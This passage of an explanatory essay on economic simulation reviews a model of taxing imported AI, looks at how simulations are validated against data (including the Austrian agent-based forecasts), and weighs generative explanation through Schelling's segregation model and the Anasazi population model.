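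The gap between the two taxes is surprisingly large, given that a 30% income tax on a 5% return takes 1.5% of a person's wealth, the same as a 1.5% wealth tax. A likely explanation is that the average return on capital falls to around zero late in the simulation, so an income tax then collects little while a wealth tax still takes the same share of wealth. Wossnig accepts that the result depends partly on how the model generates wealth.

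It also shows little about incomes. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a mathematical analysis, finds that a tax on AI that funds a basic income reduces income inequality in the short run. It can reduce inequality more than a tax on other capital, because ownership of AI is more unequal. The two results are compatible because equal payments can raise poor households' incomes immediately without breaking up large fortunes.

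### Avoidance and capital flight

Taxpayers in the model respond to a wealth tax by moving capital abroad and by reporting less of what they own. Wossnig assumes that each percentage point of tax drives about 2% of household wealth abroad. The figure comes from *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2025), which found that one more percentage point of tax reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers in Scandinavia by about 2%.

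Wossnig corrected an earlier version of the model in which offshore accounts grew without limit, which implied that almost all taxable wealth had left the country. In the new version, only 7.6% of household wealth is offshore at a 5% tax, and including it changes the Gini by about 0.01.

The assumption about avoidance is harder to defend. Wossnig uses an elasticity of 0.75, so one more percentage point of tax reduces reported wealth by only about 0.75%. Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes*, calculated values of 0.7 and 0.8 for two Swiss cantons from the number of people who reported wealth just below the tax threshold. But they treat these values as lower bounds. In their main estimate, a tax cut of one percentage point raises reported wealth by 43%.

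The Swiss figure probably overstates the response in a larger country, because people can easily move between small cantons and Swiss taxpayers report their own financial wealth. But Brülhart and colleagues list studies from the Netherlands, Denmark and Catalonia with responses of 14% to 32%, many times larger than Wossnig's. Heavier avoidance would weaken the tax and make the measured Gini less reliable, because it would exclude hidden wealth.

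The simulated government can also take shares at their book value without lowering their price. Wossnig therefore treats the fall in inequality as an upper limit on what a real tax could achieve.

### Taxes on a foreign company's fees

Wossnig then gives the AI to a foreign owner and compares several taxes. A digital levy takes 10% of AI revenue in the country where people use the AI. A withholding tax keeps 30% of the licence fee before it goes abroad, and the government shares the money equally among residents.

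| Policy | Revenue from capital, % of output | Foreign ownership of capital | Wealth Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0.0 | 69% | 0.544 |
| 15% robot tax | 1.5 | 64% | 0.540 |
| 10% digital levy | 3.7 | 51% | 0.535 |
| 30% withholding tax | 4.0 | 40% | 0.506 |
| Robot tax and digital levy | 5.2 | 48% | 0.531 |

Wossnig concludes that a country should tax AI revenue or licence fees at source, because a robot tax misses the income that lasts. The revenue figures support this less clearly than they seem to, because the taxes have different rates and cover different amounts of income. Dividing revenue by the tax rate gives a taxable income of about 10% of output for the robot tax and 13% for the licence fee. At the same 15% rate, a tax on the fee would raise about 2% of output, not much more than the robot tax. The digital levy applies to income worth about 37% of output, so only about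 a third of its revenue comes from the fee.

The evidence on ownership is stronger. For each 1% of output that the government collects, foreign ownership falls by about 3 percentage points with the robot tax, 5 with the digital levy and 7 with the withholding tax. A tax on the fee directly reduces the money the foreign owner can use to buy shares.

The robot tax may also be harder to collect than Wossnig assumes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, cites researchers who doubt that governments can define and administer such a tax.

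Moving the servers abroad doesn't reduce revenue from the digital levy, because the levy depends on where people use the AI. But the company can route its fees through a country with lower taxes. When Wossnig allows this, revenue from a combined set of taxes falls from 7.6% to 5.3% of output as the owner becomes better at shifting income, and foreign ownership rises from 34% to 48%. The company may also supply less AI when its fees are taxed, which in one experiment reduces output to about 78% of its untaxed level.

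The model leaves out retaliation by the company's home government. Wossnig notes that the United States has threatened tariffs over digital taxes and that Canada has repealed its digital tax.

Competition could solve the ownership problem without a tax. If free or cheap rival models push the licence fee towards zero, foreign ownership also falls towards zero, but the government has no fee left to tax.

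### Why foreign ownership reaches 70%

The drift to about 70% occurs because the basic version of the model has no trade in goods. The foreign owner can't spend its fees on the country's exports, so it has to buy the country's assets. If it spends all its after-tax fees on goods instead, it ends up owning none of the capital, but the country's output still settles about 25% to 30% lower because less of it is available for investment at home. Wossnig considers an even split between goods and assets the most realistic assumption.

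The licence fee is equally important. In a version without one, foreigners start with 60% of the capital, but domestic savers and the government gradually buy them out, and the foreign share drops below 5% after about 170 periods even without a tax.

Most runs fix the fee at a quarter of value added in the cognitive half. Wossnig calls this conservative because AI companies may gain pricing power as customers come to depend on them. If the fee rises to about a quarter of total output, foreign ownership reaches 82%. But competition could also lower the fee, and Wossnig acknowledges that the leading AI companies were still losing money when the paper appeared. The policies keep the same order when the fee varies from a tenth to two-fifths of value added in the cognitive half.

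### Countries that own the AI and countries that import it

If residents own the AI, the fees stay in the country and foreign ownership does not grow. But wealth inequality among residents is higher, with a Gini of about 0.60 instead of the 0.54 in a country that imports its AI. This is partly because the people who profit most from imported AI live abroad.

Wossnig therefore recommends different policies for the two cases. A country such as the United States can tax the owners' wealth, dividends and capital gains, although its AI companies might move some of their activity abroad. A country such as Britain can't tax the wealth of foreign owners, so it needs a levy on AI revenue or on the fees.

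The wealth tax is much weaker in this comparison than in the earlier experiment. A 5% tax lowers the Gini only from about 0.60 to about 0.54, whereas the same rate gave 0.17 in the version without licence fees. The two versions differ in several ways, but the gap is too large to safely quote 0.15 as the general effect of a wealth tax. The distinction between taxing resident and foreign owners is safer to generalise because it depends on whom a government can legally tax.

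### What drives the results

The choice of random seed has little effect on the results. In a check with 16 seeds, foreign ownership varied by at most about 0.2 percentage points. Wossnig averaged the runs over ten seeds in the first wealth-tax experiment and five in the comparison of AI taxes.

The parameters matter far more. In about 1,150 runs, Wossnig varied eight of them and estimated how much of the variation in the results each explained, where 1 is roughly all of it. For the wealth Gini, the size of the differences in returns scored 0.61 and their persistence 0.24. Avoidance and capital flight each scored about 0.05, although a second set of runs gave values nearer 0.13. These low scores apply only to the values tested, so a response as strong as the Swiss one could still matter.

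A single parameter, how easily capital can replace labour, scored about 1.0 for the government's finances. Economists disagree about the parameter's value, so the model's findings on which governments stay solvent are less secure than its findings on inequality.

The model assumes that output is always at its potential, so it cannot produce a recession. When households lose wages they buy less, but investment automatically rises to make up the difference. Wossnig adds unemployment in a separate calculation that divides the same total wages among fewer workers. This gives an unemployment rate of 10% to 20% under moderate assumptions, but the rate changes by more than 20 percentage points depending on how much of the displaced work turns into unemployment. The calculation leaves output unchanged, so it cannot capture the fall in demand that matters so much in Dosi and colleagues' model.

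Wossnig is the paper's only author, and an independent reconstruction of the program, like the one Hayes made of World3, would be a useful check.

### What the accounting tests prove

Wossnig reports that the accounts balance to the limit of the computer's precision. This is good evidence that the program doesn't create or lose money by mistake, but not that households, firms and governments would behave as they do in the model.

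Suppose households in the invented economy cut their purchases from 80 to 60. The firm might reduce output to 80 and pay 7 in dividends instead of 27, which would be a recession. Or it might avoid a recession by keeping output at 100 and borrowing to invest the unsold 20 in new machines. Every row balances in both cases, so the accounting doesn't determine which one happens. Wossnig's model always follows the second course because of a rule about investment.

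Nikiforos and Zezza make the same point in general terms. If a model has 40 unknowns and the accounting supplies 15 independent equations, the modeller has to supply the other 25 from assumptions about behaviour. Standard models with full employment also satisfy the accounting rules, although most economists who call their models stock-flow consistent assume that demand determines output. The label therefore does not indicate which view a model takes.

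A model's accounts can balance even when its results are impossible. In two of Wossnig's scenarios, the government funds a basic income with a 15% income tax and covers the shortfall by borrowing at 2% interest. By the end, it owes about 420 times annual output, and the accounts still balance because someone holds every bond. Real lenders would have stopped lending long before then, but the model has no rule that lets them refuse.

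## Validation: how a simulation can be tested against data

Balanced accounts, such as those in Wossnig's model, are only one test of a simulation. A thorough check has to establish separately whether the program does what the modeller intended, whether its rules match what researchers know about the real process, and whether its output matches data that the modeller did not use to fit it. The strongest positive result on the last test comes from an agent-based model of Austria, which forecast GDP about as accurately as some standard models.

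### Checking the program

Balancing the accounts helps only with the first question. Another check is whether the units on both sides of an equation agree. In Bass's equation, p and q are rates per year and the share of adopters has no unit, so multiplying by the number of remaining firms gives firms per year, as it should. If a programmer typed the number of adopters instead of the share, one term would be in firms squared per year, and a unit check would catch the error before anyone ran the model.

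Besides shortening the time step, modellers can compare the program's results with an exact solution if there is one. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) point out in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that this comparison is limited because people write simulations mainly for cases that have no exact solution.

### Checking the rules

Jay Forrester and Peter Senge published a classic list of tests for system dynamics models in 1980. *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling* describes 17 tests in three groups, covering a model's structure, its behaviour and the policies that modellers recommend based on it.

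A modeller can do some of these tests without running the simulation, by comparing each rule with what people do and each parameter with a measurement. The labour-force share of 102% in Nebel and colleagues' refitted World3 fails the parameter test however much it improves the fit.

An extreme-conditions test uses inputs for which the right answer is obvious. A factory with no workers should produce nothing, and a government with debts equal to 420 years of output should be unable to borrow. Wossnig's model fails the second test. Such failures matter for simulations of AI futures because these simulations often run far outside observed conditions.

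A modeller can also remove a feedback loop to see how the results change. In the example of 1,000 firms, setting q to zero removes imitation. The number of adopters after ten years then falls from 758 to 181, and the S-shaped curve disappears. If the curve had kept its shape, imitation could not have caused it. By contrast, removing the loops behind World3's collapse would barely change the model's output before 2000.

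In *Formal aspects of model validity and validation in system dynamics*, the industrial engineer Barlas sets out three stages of testing. Modellers first compare the model's structure with what they know about the real system. They then run the model under unusual conditions, such as extreme inputs or a missing feedback loop, to expose structural faults. Last, they compare its trends and cycles with history. Barlas puts structure first because these models are supposed to represent causes. A model can reproduce history for the wrong reasons, and a modeller who sees a good fit first may stop looking for structural faults.

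### Two growth curves with the same beginning

Different models or parameter values can reproduce the same data equally well, which is called equifinality. Suppose the number of customers for a new product starts at 1 and follows an S-shaped curve:

customers = ceiling / (1 + (ceiling − 1) × e^(−growth rate × time))

The table compares a ceiling of 100 with a ceiling of 10,000. The growth rate is 0.5 in the first two columns of results and about 3% higher in the last.

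| Time | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 10,000 | Ceiling 100, slightly faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 16.9 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| 8 | 35.5 | 54.3 | 38.6 |
| 12 | 80 | 388 | 83 |

At time 4, the first two curves differ by about 6%, which ordinary measurement error could hide. Even perfect data for that date would not show which model is right, because a slightly higher growth rate for the lower curve would close the gap. By time 12, one market is almost five times as large as the other.

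More data from the early period would help only slowly. Measuring the ceiling directly, for example by counting the people who could use the product, would be much better. Similarly, measurements of AI's effect on research could narrow Sytsma's sampling ranges.

A second kind of data, such as a small survey of potential customers, can also distinguish the curves when the sales figures can't. At time 4, about one in 14 potential customers has already bought the product if the ceiling is 100, but only about one in 1,350 if it is 10,000. Similarly, total employment alone could not test del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' model of occupations, but data on job separations helped to do so.

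Another option is to intervene. Suppose the seller gives the product to 40 more people at time 4, bringing the total to about 47, and they spread it as other customers do. Growth then rises from 3.2 to about 12 customers per unit of time with the low ceiling, and from 3.7 to about 23 with the high one.

Finally, the modeller can wait for more data. Growth is fastest at half the ceiling, which the smaller market reaches at about time 9 and the larger one at about time 18. Data from near that point are the most informative, but by then the seller may already have built a factory of the wrong size.

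### Fitting agent-based models

Agent-based models often have dozens of parameters, which makes equifinality harder to avoid. In a 2007 review, Paul Windrum, Giorgio Fagiolo and Alessio Moneta described three ways economists were dealing with it.

In indirect calibration, researchers list known patterns, such as the distribution of firm sizes, and keep the parameter values that reproduce them. Dosi and colleagues' model, which reproduces more than 30 patterns, follows this approach. In another method, named after Claudia Werker and Thomas Brenner, researchers use data to narrow each parameter's range before running any simulations. They then discard the combinations whose output conflicts with the evidence and keep all the rest. History-friendly modelling instead uses detailed case studies to reconstruct the history of one industry, such as computers. It draws on richer evidence, but many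 different models could reproduce the same history.

Newer statistical methods make it practical to keep a whole range of parameter values. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024) used neural posterior estimation. They ran their model with many randomly drawn parameter values and trained a neural network on the results to learn which values tend to produce which output. Given real data, the network then estimated how probable each value was. They also used density ratio estimation, in which a network learns how much more probable the data are under particular parameter values than on average.

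For the two growth curves, such a method should return a wide range of possible ceilings at time 4, which is the right answer. But it can't show that the curve itself is wrong, because it calculates all the probabilities by assuming that the model's structure is right.

Wiese and colleagues estimated Bayes factors to compare two model structures. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under the other, with each probability averaged over the parameter values that the model allowed beforehand. This penalises needless flexibility, because the observed data have only a small probability under a model that could have produced almost anything.

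### Forecasting Austria's economy

Most agent-based models of whole economies have been built to reproduce general patterns rather than one country's figures. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) mentions an early exception, a 1974 model by Barbara Bergmann that fitted US statistics for 1967 to 1970. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a model could forecast.

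Their model represents Austria at full scale, with almost 8.9 million people and firms in 62 industries. Most parameters come directly from national accounts, government statistics and banking rules, which leaves few to adjust until the output looks right. People and firms follow simple rules, some of which depend on the growth and inflation they expect.

Poledna and colleagues started the model from each of 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019. They ran it up to 12 quarters ahead and averaged 500 runs each time. They compared its forecasts with those of four other models:

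- an autoregressive (AR) model, which predicts each series from its own last value;
- a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts several series from the last values of all of them;
- a vector error correction model (VECM), which adds long-run relationships between the series;
- a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, the forward-looking kind that central banks use.

The table converts their results into typical errors in the level of GDP, in percent.

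| Model | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| AR | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| DSGE | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Agent-based | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| VECM | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

At a horizon of 12 quarters, the agent-based model's error was 49% smaller than the VAR's, but so was the error of the AR model, which is a one-line formula. The VECM had a smaller error than the agent-based model at every horizon.

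The agent-based model's GDP forecasts also did not differ significantly in accuracy from those of the VAR or AR model at any horizon. One reason is that the forecasts overlap. Ten years contain only about three separate 12-quarter periods, so even a large difference could be luck. An earlier version of the paper, *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (Poledna, Miess and Hommes, 2020), stated in its abstract that the model could "significantly outperform" VAR and DSGE models in the long run. The published abstract says only that the model can compete with them.

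Matching a standard model is still an achievement, because millions of simulated decisions could easily have produced nonsense, and critics had long argued that agent-based models could fit any data but couldn't forecast. But the match is weaker evidence for the model's rules than it looks. The simulated people and firms use AR formulas to form their expectations, and the model also uses AR formulas for exports and imports. This probably explains part of the similarity to the AR model, whose inflation errors were within 2% of the agent-based model's at every horizon.

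Forecast accuracy varied by industry. At 12 quarters, the agent-based model had a smaller error than a VAR in construction, but its error in real estate was 3.7 times the VAR's. A model can therefore forecast total GDP well while making large errors for individual industries.

The test also didn't show how well the model would have forecast in real time, because Poledna and colleagues used final, revised data, whereas a forecaster in 2010 would have had only early estimates. Austria's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others and are essential to the model, are published four to five years late.

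### Later tests of the Austrian model

Wiese and colleagues reran the Austrian model for 38 countries. Its GDP errors were 3% to 12% larger than those of an AR model, while its investment errors were about 30% smaller. They scored individual runs, which is a harsher standard than scoring the average of 500.

Wiese and colleagues also built an extended version with a housing market and seven calibrated parameters. With neural posterior estimation, its GDP errors were 41% smaller than the AR model's at one quarter and 62% smaller at three years. About 65% of the Bayes factors favoured it over the Austrian model. Such large gains are surprising because AR models are usually hard to beat. They chose the seven parameters because these seemed to improve forecasts the most, which would make the test easier if those forecasts included the test years. An independent team should replicate the result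 before anyone relies on it.

*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) gives a real example of equifinality with a much smaller model, which uses about 2,000 simulated workers and one input-output table per forecast. Firms appear when demand is unmet and close when they run out of wealth. For Austria, the average error in forecasts of the next year's growth was 1.22 percentage points over nine years. In the five years that Jaraiz classes as free of crisis, it was 0.42 points, close to the 0.48 of Austria's best professional forecaster. The nine-year figure is the fairer measure because forecasters don't know in advance which years will be free of crisis.

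Jaraiz measures error differently from Poledna and colleagues, so the two models can't be ranked. But if a model with 2,000 workers can forecast Austrian growth reasonably well, accurate forecasts don't show that the larger model's detail is necessary or correct. With the same rules, Jaraiz's forecasts were too high by an average of 3.7 percentage points a year for Germany and 2.8 for France, so success in Austria did not establish that the rules were generally right.

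Crises would be an even harder test, because extrapolating recent growth fails when the economy changes direction. Hommes and Poledna's *Forecasting economic crises* develops an agent-based model of the euro area to forecast them, covering the 2008 recession, the sovereign debt crisis and Covid-19.

### Why nobody can verify a model

Oreskes and colleagues argue that no amount of such testing can prove a model of the real world true. Proof is possible only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where every relevant fact is given. Models of groundwater, climate or an economy are open because some inputs are unknown, measurements depend on their own assumptions, and factors outside the model can always affect the outcome.

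A successful prediction doesn't prove that a model is right. If a model implies that output will rise and it does, the model may be right, but a different model may also explain the rise, or two errors may have cancelled out, as they did in World3's population total.

Testing a model against held-back data is less of a safeguard than it seems. Oreskes and colleagues describe groundwater modellers who fitted a model to half their data and then compared it with the other half. The fit was usually poor, so they adjusted the model again, which made the second half part of the calibration. A review of five groundwater models used for real predictions found that none had been accurate. Some had the wrong structure, while others did not account for later changes in conditions.

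The logical argument is sound, but it applies to every scientific theory, as Oreskes and colleagues accept. No model can be proven true, but some still deserve more confidence than others. They conclude that evidence can confirm a model only by degrees, and that models are mainly useful for guiding further research. Oreskes (1998), in *Evaluation (not validation) of quantitative models*, therefore prefers "evaluation" because "validation" presupposes that the model will pass. Partial confirmation is usually enough for a decision-maker. An insurer, for example, needs to know how often its estimates have been wrong, but it doesn't need a proven theory of fire.

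### Whether usefulness can replace truth

Sterman (2002), in *All models are wrong*, agrees that no model can be proven true and concludes that modellers should aim for usefulness. He recommends that they run many kinds of test, publish enough detail for others to repeat the work, and invite critics to look for faults. He also warns that results usually depend more on what a model leaves out and how it represents decisions than on its parameter values, but that modellers rarely test those choices.

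This is good practical advice, but "useful" needs a standard. An earlier paper, *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models* (Sterman, 1983), quotes the view that "convincing" or "inspiring confidence" is a better description of a model than "valid". But a false model can also be convincing. At time 4, a seller could be equally confident in either growth curve, and one of them would lead the seller to build a factory of the wrong size.

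Defining validity as fitness for a purpose has a similar weakness. Oreskes and colleagues note that someone has to decide what counts as good enough, and may relax the standard until the model passes.

Sterman's criticism of Nordhaus's climate model shows why a model must be accurate to be useful. In the original version, 36% of carbon emissions vanished instead of going into the air, the oceans or plants. Sterman objected that this broke the conservation of matter, and that correcting it would produce more warming from the same emissions and weaken Nordhaus's case for a low carbon tax. Sterman also calls it a serious error to skip the comparison with historical data, even when a model is meant only to give insight.

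How much of a model has to be true depends on its use. Lane distinguishes models used to answer a specific question from those used to explore policies, investigate which mechanisms matter or challenge assumptions. An autoregressive model doesn't explain why GDP changes, but it is useful for forecasting if its forecasts are accurate. Accurate forecasts would not justify using it to choose a tax, because a model used for that has to represent correctly how people would respond. Forrester's hand calculation for General Electric needed only correct arithmetic to show that hiring rules could make employment swing. To show that they had done so in GE's appliance plants, Forrester also needed evidence about how the managers hired.

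## Generative explanation: what it shows to reproduce a pattern

Many agent-based modellers claim that nobody has explained a social pattern until they can produce it from rules for individuals. Two well-known models are good tests of this claim. Schelling's model of segregation shows that two groups can separate without strong prejudice, and a simulation of a farming people in prehistoric Arizona reproduces most of a 500-year population record. In both cases, showing that the same rules operated in the real world is much harder than reproducing the pattern.

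### Growing a pattern from rules

Joshua Epstein, one of the creators of Sugarscape, calls this approach generative explanation. To explain why wealth is unequal, for example, a researcher specifies individuals who follow simple rules and know only their own surroundings, lets them interact, and checks whether inequality appears. Epstein (2005), in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, gives the motto "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it."

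Economists and game theorists often consider a pattern explained once they have proved it is an equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by changing only their own behaviour. Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, objected that such a proof explains why a pattern lasts but not how people arrived at it. Some proofs show that an equilibrium exists without giving a way to find it, so real people might need a thousand years to reach it.

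Epstein argues that a model must produce a pattern to explain it, but that producing the pattern is not enough. Simulated villagers might reach the right sites by stumbling around backwards and blindfolded, but that would not explain how real people settled. In another of his examples, two white and two black people stand in a line, which counts as segregated if people of each colour stand together. Eight of the 24 possible orders qualify, so placing people at random would produce segregation a third of the time without explaining it. Rules that produce a pattern are therefore only a candidate explanation. If several sets of rules produce the same pattern, researchers need other evidence to choose between them, such as psychology experiments on how people decide.

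The post *ABM fundamentalism* (2016) treats the motto as a condition on every social explanation. Epstein's 1999 article limits it to questions about how a pattern forms, but even this seems too strict. A stock-and-flow model can show that an epidemic peaks because it runs out of people to infect. That is a good explanation, even though the model contains no individuals. Epstein argues in *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) that such models leave out what a health authority needs to know to persuade frightened people to accept a vaccine. This is a reason to model individuals for some policies, but explanations without them can still be adequate.

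### Schelling's board

Schelling also tried the experiment with stars and zeros on a board, each representing a household. A household moves if fewer than half of its neighbours on the eight surrounding squares are of its own kind, and it goes to the nearest vacant square where at least half would be. Households don't plan ahead or coordinate.

A small invented board shows how this works. It has four A households, four B households and four vacant squares, marked with dots.

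| Start | After one move | After two moves | After three moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B · A | A · B A | A · B A | A A B · |
| · A B B | · A B B | · A B B | · A B B |
| · · A B | · · A B | · A · B | · A · B |

Three households are dissatisfied at the start, and they move in order from left to right. The B in the top row has one B among its three neighbours, so it moves one square to the right. The A in the bottom row has one A among its four neighbours and moves one square to the left. The A in the top right corner started with two B neighbours and has three after the first move. It moves two squares to the left.

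Every household is now satisfied, with all the As in the left half and all the Bs in the right. The average share of a household's neighbours who are of its own kind has risen from 41% to 70%, although no household required more than 50%.

Schelling's own board had 208 squares and 138 households. As the households moved, the average share of like neighbours rose from about half to about four-fifths, and the number of households with no neighbours of the other kind rose from 13 to 54. When Schelling moved the households in a different order, two-thirds of them ended up with no neighbours of the other kind. The rule doesn't require this segregation. A regular checkerboard pattern would also satisfy everyone, giving each household away from the edges four neighbours of each kind, but the moves don't produce that pattern.

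How much households separate depends on how strong their preference is. When they wanted only about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, they separated only slightly, and fewer than 60% of their neighbours were like them. Households that refused to be outnumbered separated much more. Separation was almost as strong in another version, where households wanted their own kind on three of the eight surrounding squares and did not care who lived on the rest. Just over 75% of their neighbours were like them.

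Zhang (2011), in *Tipping and Residential Segregation*, describes a version of Schelling's segregation model in which everyone prefers a mixed neighbourhood, yet complete segregation occurs almost all the time because it is less likely than other patterns to tip into a different one. But when Schelling gave households an upper limit on like neighbours as well as a lower one, they formed mixed patterns. In the program *The Schelling model of segregation*, changing the test for accepting a new home can also change the outcome dramatically.

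These experiments show that segregation does not require a strong wish to live apart, so a map of a divided city is weak evidence about what its residents want. They do not show that real cities became divided in this way, because a law that kept one group out of certain districts could produce the same map. Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and the separation of rich from poor, and accepted that both might matter more than individual choice. The notebook page *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has nothing to do with the origins of American racial segregation. Even if that is right, the model gives reason to think segregation could persist after a government removed its original cause.

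### The Anasazi of Long House Valley

Axtell, Epstein and colleagues (2002), in *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi*, tried to reproduce the history of Long House Valley, an area of 96 square kilometres in northeastern Arizona. The Anasazi, ancestors of the modern Pueblo peoples, farmed maize there until they left in about 1300.

The simulated environment is based on physical evidence. Tree rings record droughts, and sediments and pollen provide information about groundwater and soil. Axtell and colleagues used this evidence to estimate how much maize each hectare could produce each year. They then added households with these rules.

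- A household has five people, who need 800 kg of maize a year between them. It can store up to two years' supply.
- Each April, it adds its stored maize to the harvest it expects, based on last year's. With 300 kg in store and a harvest of 450 kg last year, for example, it would expect to fall 50 kg short and would look for a new plot.
- It takes the nearest unused plot that should feed the family, and lives within a kilometre of it on less productive land, as close to water as possible.
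- If no plot is good enough, it leaves the valley.
- Daughters form new households when they marry.

An earlier version of the model produced far too many people, and attempts to reduce the number made the population collapse too early. Axtell and colleagues therefore let households differ more. They adjusted eight parameters to bring the simulated number of households as close as possible to the archaeological record. Six of these governed births, deaths and household formation, and two governed harvests. The best-fitting value for the average harvest was about 0.6, compared with 1.0 in the earlier version.

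The simulated population then followed the record closely from 800 to 1300, rising and falling at about the right times, though it was too low for the first 200 years and somewhat too high at its peak just after 1100. This match is partly a product of the fitting, because the archaeological record does not easily provide the demographic figures the model needs, according to *Modeling Environmental and Demographic Effects on Population Size*. The locations of the settlements are better evidence, because the search used only the number of households. Simulated settlements clustered along the edges of the farming zones and gradually moved north, as the real ones did. Other researchers can test how much these results depend on the settings by using *Artificial Anasazi*, a replication of the model in the Computational Model Library.

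The simulation's main failure is that the valley never empties. The population falls sharply around 1300, but some people remain in small settlements in the north. Axtell and colleagues conclude that the land could still have supported some people, who must have left for social reasons, perhaps because the group had become too small to maintain its institutions. They also suggest that disease combined with poor nutrition might have killed more people than the model allows for. Both ideas are plausible, but the conclusion that people could have stayed depends on the fitted harvest and on the rule for when a household leaves.

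### Whether this counts as an explanation

Axtell and colleagues write that their model "goes a long way toward explaining this history." The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff disagrees in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies* (2009). A simulated car crash explains a broken windscreen because engineers know the laws of motion and have measured the car, but nobody can observe how the Anasazi made decisions. Studies of later peoples may not apply, since small farming societies differ widely in habits such as sharing and mutual help. The model also uses the same household rules throughout, although people may behave differently when they settle an empty valley, when it is crowded, during its slow decline and during its final collapse.

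Grüne-Yanoff also rejects the more modest claim that the model contributes by giving a possible causal history. Changing the parameters and rules could produce thousands of possible histories, and Grüne-Yanoff sees no good way to choose among them. Having only two or three would bring researchers close to the real one. One supporting example wrongly treats a version with individuals instead of households as a successful simulation, when Axtell and colleagues had only proposed it. But their results do show the problem on a smaller scale, since the best range for the age at which households die out was 26 to 32 years by one measure of error and 30 to 39 by another.

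Grüne-Yanoff thinks simulations can instead show how simpler abilities combine to produce a whole system's behaviour. In one climate model, researchers kept the simulated atmosphere stable by assuming that it loses no energy to friction. The assumption is false, so it can't be what keeps the real atmosphere stable, but it shows that something has to perform that function. In Grüne-Yanoff's view, the Anasazi model does not achieve even this, because it fails to reproduce the abandonment.

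One reply is that this standard would rule out most of history and social science. An explanation can identify one cause without listing them all. For example, historians can have good evidence that a drought contributed to a famine, even though they have no confirmed laws of behaviour for people who died centuries ago.

Epstein also denies that having many candidate explanations is a weakness. Hurricane forecasters use several different models, and scientists in every field collect new evidence to decide between theories. This is a good answer when new evidence is available, but there may never be any for the Anasazi.

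Casini and Dardashti (2016) give a better reply in *How Theoretical Explorations Explain*. They argue that a simple model explains a result when researchers vary the model's assumptions and find which factor makes the result robust. If poor harvests reduced the population in each of thousands of versions of the Anasazi model, those versions would amount to one explanation with uncertain details rather than thousands of rival ones. Grüne-Yanoff is still right that a good fit does not confirm the household rules.

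### Four different achievements

Much of this dispute comes from using the word "explain" for several achievements that need different evidence.

| Achievement | What it requires | Schelling's model | Anasazi model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing that an outcome is possible | Rules that produce it | Yes, for segregation | Yes for the growth and decline, no for the abandonment |
| Showing that it does not need a supposed cause | Believable rules that produce it without that cause | Yes, for a strong wish to live apart | Yes, for war or disease as causes of the decline |
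| Identifying the actual cause | Evidence that the rules operated in the real case, and evidence against rival explanations | No | Some evidence that harvests mattered |
| Forecasting | Accurate results for events that the modellers did not know about | Not tested | Not attempted |

A model can show that an outcome does not need a supposed cause only if the model's rules are believable. The blindfolded villagers would reach their settlements without caring about maize, but this would not show that maize was unimportant to real farmers.

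Neither model shows that its rules are necessary, since other rules might produce the same result. Marks explains that economists often prefer algebra partly because a proof can establish which conditions are necessary as well as which are sufficient.

### Purposes other than prediction

Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, lists 16 reasons to build a model besides prediction. They include explaining, guiding data collection, narrowing the range of plausible outcomes, revealing trade-offs and educating the public. Epstein argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic might spread is already using a model with hidden assumptions. Writing the model down lets other people check it. Epstein points out that plate tectonics explains earthquakes but can't predict when and where the next one will happen.

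Thompson and Derr (2009), in *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict*, reply that plate tectonics does predict roughly where earthquakes occur, and that it is a weak explanation of exactly the details it cannot predict. Epstein mainly uses "prediction" to mean forecasts of particular events, while Thompson and Derr include any expectation about what researchers will find. One of Epstein's own examples is a prediction by their definition, because Maxwell's equations implied the existence of radio waves before anyone had looked for them.

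Thompson and Derr also use Schelling's model to predict that mixed neighbourhoods contain intolerant people who are trying to leave and that segregated ones contain tolerant people, but they did not test this. They assume that unhappy families receive new homes at random, so people who want to live apart keep landing in mixed areas. Under Schelling's own rule, households move only to places that satisfy them, and stronger demands led to more separation. A survey that found tolerant people in mixed neighbourhoods would therefore count against Thompson and Derr's version but not against Schelling's.

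A more serious objection to Epstein's list is that a modeller could use it to avoid ever being wrong. Some of the purposes do allow for failure. A model meant to narrow the range of outcomes fails if the real outcome falls outside that range, and a model meant to explain fails if evidence contradicts its rules. But it is hard to say what would count as failure for a model meant to suggest analogies or encourage a scientific habit of mind. The objection is therefore strongest when a modeller adopts one of these vaguer purposes after a bad result. Stating the purpose and what would count as failure in advance would prevent this.

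The evidence for a model's rules also matters more when the model is not expected to predict. Epstein considers the Anasazi model explanatory but does not insist that it is predictive, so its value depends on whether its rules correctly describe how people made decisions.

Axtell and colleagues reported that their model did not reproduce the valley's complete abandonment, and they treated this failure as a clue to social causes. But if a good fit supports the environmental explanation and a bad fit is taken only as a sign of missing social factors, no population record could count against the model. Researchers could test the social explanation with evidence from outside the simulation, such as signs in the ruins that the last households left together while their fields could still feed them.
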